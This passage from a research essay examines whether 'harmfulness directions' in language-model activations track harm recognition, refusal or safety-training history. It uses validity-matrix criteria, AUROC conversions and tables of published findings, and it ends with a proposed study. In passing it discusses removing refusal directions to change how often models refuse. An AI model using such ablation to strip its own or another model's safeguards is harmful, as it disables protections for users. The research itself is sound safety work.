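The most serious gap is in the third row, where nobody seems to have published the correlation between harm scores and the model's own answers about the same prompts. Researchers would normally use that correlation to validate a harm score.

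The 0.07 is new arithmetic on the four-way table for the most covert misconduct requests. For two yes-or-no measures, the ordinary correlation is

$$r = \frac{31 \times 7 - 60 \times 2}{\sqrt{91 \times 9 \times 33 \times 67}} \approx 0.07$$

The correlation is low partly because the two splits differ so much (91% and 33%) that it could not have exceeded 0.22. Adding an equal number of legitimate requests would raise the correlation to about 0.3, so this entry depends heavily on which prompts the researcher includes.

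### Results across models and checkpoints

Safety-training history needs its own table because it doesn't vary between prompts. In a new result, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that OLMo-3 7B's safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference optimisation (*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*).

| Property | Change over post-training | Study and models |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of harm probes | no systematic rise | Weng and colleagues; 18 pairs |
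| AUROC of the base model's harm direction on the chat model | at most 0.010 below the chat model's own direction in three families, 0.057 below in Gemma 3 | Llorente-Saguer; four families |
| Gap between harmful and harmless averages | little change | Maruyama and Pace; OLMo 3 7B |
| Orientation of harm directions | large turn at supervised fine-tuning | Maruyama and Pace; OLMo 3 7B |
| Refusals of harmful requests | from 48% to 90% | Kissane and colleagues; three pairs |
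| Writing of refusing words by MLP layers | rises in every pair | Weng and colleagues; 18 pairs |
| Refusal direction | cosine of only 0.155 with its precursor | *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*; OLMo-3 7B |
| Safety-related values | rise, then fall | Sun and colleagues; OLMo-3 7B |
| Largest reduction in harmful answers at little cost to other abilities | from 47% to 99% | Orgad and colleagues; OLMo-3 7B |
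| Harm judgements that the model states | Empty | – |
| Any of these in a matched copy trained without safety examples | Empty | – |

Measures of refusal change a lot over post-training, while measures of recognition mostly change in orientation. That change in orientation may have little to do with harm. Maruyama and Pace found that the average activations for harmless prompts moved at the same points in training as those for harmful ones, which suggests a general shift in the model's activations.

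Training also changed where the refusal direction lies, so it apparently did more than strengthen an existing direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that the direction is in the lowest-variance tenth of the activation space in the finished OLMo-3, while its precursor in the base model is at about the 37th percentile of variance.

Because the last row of the table is empty, none of these changes is clearly an effect of safety training in particular.

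### Why the figures are not correlations

A Campbell-Fiske matrix contains correlations between scores for the same cases, and few of these figures are correlations. Cosines, as explained earlier, don't reliably indicate how scores correlate. Transfer fractions and percentage changes describe averages rather than individual prompts. For example, refusals can fall from 85% to 6% whether or not the requests still refused are the ones the model represents as most harmful.

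Of the statistics in the tables, only AUROC converts easily, and only under assumptions. Suppose that scores follow normal curves of equal variance in both groups, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is the AUROC, which gives

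$$d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

If the groups are also equal in size, their averages lie $d/2$ on either side of the overall average. The difference between groups therefore contributes $d^2/4$ to a total variance of $1 + d^2/4$, and the correlation is the square root of its share:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}$$

Llorente-Saguer's average AUROC of 0.982 converts to a $d$ of 2.97 and a correlation of about 0.83. The AUROC of about 0.90 from a nearly untrained OLMo 3 network converts to a $d$ of 1.81 and a correlation of about 0.67. Even this second correlation is higher than the 0.46 between self-ratings and teammates' ratings in some of Campbell and Fiske's best data.

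These correlations are with the dataset's label, not the model's own judgement. If a model misjudges a request, a good measure of what the model recognises should disagree with the label. A high correlation with the label therefore can't fill the empty recognition cell.

The correlation also changes sharply with the test prompts. Mishra and colleagues applied their instruction-token scores to three sets:

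| Test prompts | Median AUROC | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from familiar collections | at least 0.998 | at least 0.90 |
| Prompts from other collections | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Requests reworded to resemble the opposite class | 0.62 | 0.21 |

(The correlations assume groups of equal size, which the last two sets did not have. Adjusting for this lowers them only slightly.)

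On the reworded requests, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.75, though it had many more training examples than Latent Guard. Giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 examples per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65. Linear probes on the instruction token reached 0.81, and classifiers trained on a separate model's text embeddings reached 0.79 to 0.81. The embedding model does not answer or refuse requests, so most of what the probes detected is available from the text alone. The probes had a clear advantage only on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, where their AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the matching embedding classifier. This advantage appeared in all 15 models and is some evidence that the activations contain more information about harm than the embeddings do.

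### A verdict on each criterion

Converting the four AUROCs that Mishra and colleagues report for the other collections gives part of a matrix:

| Activation score | Correlation with the dataset's harm label | Correlation with the model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction token | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Post-instruction token | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Refusal passes the first criterion, which requires different methods of measuring a trait to agree. The post-instruction score correlates at 0.76 with refusals, and removing refusal directions changes how often models refuse. The 0.76 is uncertain because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases. A language model rechecked 135 replies to harmful requests that the phrase list had counted as answers, and classified only 13 as giving harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words.

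Recognition is untested on the first criterion because no published result correlates stated judgements with activation scores. The reply-inversion results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two are related, but an intervention that changes the average answer doesn't show that judgements and scores rank individual requests in a similar order.

Refusal passes the one comparison available for the second criterion, because the post-instruction score agrees with refusals better than the instruction-token score does (0.76 against 0.53). The other comparison needs the correlation between the post-instruction score and the model's stated judgements, which is not available. Recognition is again untested, but it would fail if the dataset's label stood in for the model's judgement, because 0.51 is lower than both 0.53 and 0.72.

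Such a failure would not prove that the instruction-token score measures refusal. Requests that look harmful make most models refuse, so even a pure harm score would correlate with refusals. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared pairs of models on the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC of model A's score for A's own refusals on those prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the corresponding figure for model B. Their statistic is

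$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If each prompt got the same score from both models, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, because A refused exactly the prompts that B answered. The statistic would then be 0. It is positive when each model's scores follow its own decisions.

The median was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the post-instruction token. For comparison, the value for the probability that a model's reply starts with a refusing word was 0.45. The instruction-token score therefore carries little information about how one model's refusals differ from another's. This is good evidence that the score doesn't purely measure refusal, but a readiness to refuse that all the models share would also give a value near zero.

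The post-instruction token isn't a pure measure of refusal either. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used only harmful prompts and distinguished ten categories of harm from the last prompt token with an average AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.497 when the labels were shuffled. The categories differ in subject matter, so this result could reflect topic more than harmfulness, but a single refusal signal would not be enough to produce it.

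The third criterion remains untested for both traits because it requires the correlation between a recognition score and a refusal score from the same model's activations, and the published comparisons are mostly cosines. The reply directions in Qwen2.5 7B fail the equivalent test for cosines (see the section on activations).

Mishra and colleagues provide a further sign of trouble, because they also built refusal directions by contrasting refused and answered prompts at both tokens. Here is the median of their statistic on the reworded requests:

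| Contrast used to find the direction | Instruction token | Post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Refused and answered prompts | 0.13–0.15 | 0.44–0.48 |

Changing the contrast shifts the statistic by about 0.1 at most, while changing the token shifts it by more than 0.3. How closely a direction follows a model's decisions therefore depends more on the token it is read from than on whether it is called a harmfulness or a refusal direction. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the tokens carry different information. Researchers should therefore not treat evidence collected at the instruction token as evidence about a "harmfulness direction" from the post-instruction token.

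The fourth criterion is untested because it needs at least three traits. *Don't Ask* (2026) shows how a measure could fail it. The paper measures several concepts both with models' numerical self-ratings and with probes. In four of the six pairs of concepts, the correlation between the probes did not explain the correlation between the ratings, which was either stronger or had the opposite sign. Recognition and refusal could likewise be closely related in a model's answers but not in its activations.

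### The missing study

A study that could settle these verdicts would start with matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, like the "twenty pound" and "stage money" notes. Every model would need enough requests in all four combinations of harm and refusal. One of the models above refused only 23 harmless requests, which is too few. It would be better to give every model the same large set of requests than to fill the combinations with different prompts for each model, because different prompts could themselves cause differences between models. Weighting the four combinations equally in the analysis would make harm and refusal uncorrelated, so a score that measured only harm would correlate with the harm label and not with refusals.

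To measure recognition from replies, the researcher would ask about each request in a separate conversation, using several wordings and neutral answers such as "A" and "B". Recording the probability of each letter would preserve differences that a yes-or-no answer hides. For refusal, the researcher could follow Chang and colleagues and sample 20 replies to each prompt. Correlating the refusal rates from odd- and even-numbered replies gives the reliability of half the sample, $r_{\text{half}}$. The Spearman-Brown formula then estimates the reliability of all 20:

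$$\rho = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

For example, a correlation of 0.80 between the halves means a reliability of 0.89 for the full set. Every other measure would also need a reliability estimate.

For the activations, the researcher should contrast harmful with harmless prompts and refused with answered prompts, each at both tokens. The four resulting scores separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of the token. The researcher should also run the same prompts through a word-frequency classifier, a text-embedding classifier and an untrained copy of the network. Models that reason before answering need additional readings. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLP layers added a strong refusal signal only at the start of the answer.

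Interventions can also be included in the matrix if the researcher records their effect on each prompt, not only the average effect. One such score is the change in the log-odds of refusal from removing a harm direction, minus the change from removing a random direction of the same length. The researcher would calculate a similar score for stated judgements. The matrix should also include the third trait suggested earlier, how technical each request is.

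The researcher would repeat the whole matrix on a base model, the model after each post-training stage, a copy with refusal removed, and a copy fine-tuned for just as long without safety examples. Finding when recognition emerges during pretraining requires closely spaced early checkpoints. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart, and proposes an additional measure for cases where probe accuracy is already near its maximum. Matched pairs would help here too.

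Preference optimisation in OLMo-3 is especially worth studying because it may separate safety training from the tendency to refuse. If refusals fall at that stage along with the safety-related values that Sun and colleagues tracked, the model would have more safety training but refuse less. Training history could also be measured a second way, from changes to a model's weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests detectors that look for harmful fine-tuning in these changes, with harmful examples making up 1% to 100% of the data. A similar detector for safety training could be used to check developers' records.

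Correlations computed over prompts would be much more precise than correlations computed over models. With 400 equally weighted prompts, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. With only 25 models, as in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the same correlation would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.75. Comparisons between matched copies of one model are therefore more promising than correlations across unrelated models.

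Each reading of a harmfulness direction predicts a different result:

| Reading | Across prompts | Across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | The score follows the model's stated judgements more closely than its refusals, even where those judgements contradict the dataset's label. | Separation of matched pairs improves during pretraining and is equal in the copies with and without safety examples. |
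| Refusal tendency | The score follows refusals more closely than stated judgements, especially where models disagree. | The score rises and falls with the refusal rate, and a newly fitted direction separates prompts poorly once refusals are gone. |
| Safety-training history | No distinctive result, because every prompt has the same history. | The gap between groups is larger in the copy with safety examples and remains after removal of refusal. |
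| Artefact of the prompts | Text-only classifiers or an untrained network do equally well, and the score is near chance on well-matched pairs. | Training makes little difference. |

The two tokens may well match different rows, and a single score may match more than one row. Regressing the score on stated judgements and refusal rates together would estimate how much each contributes. The estimate would have to correct for reliability, because ordinary regression gives too little weight to the noisier measure.
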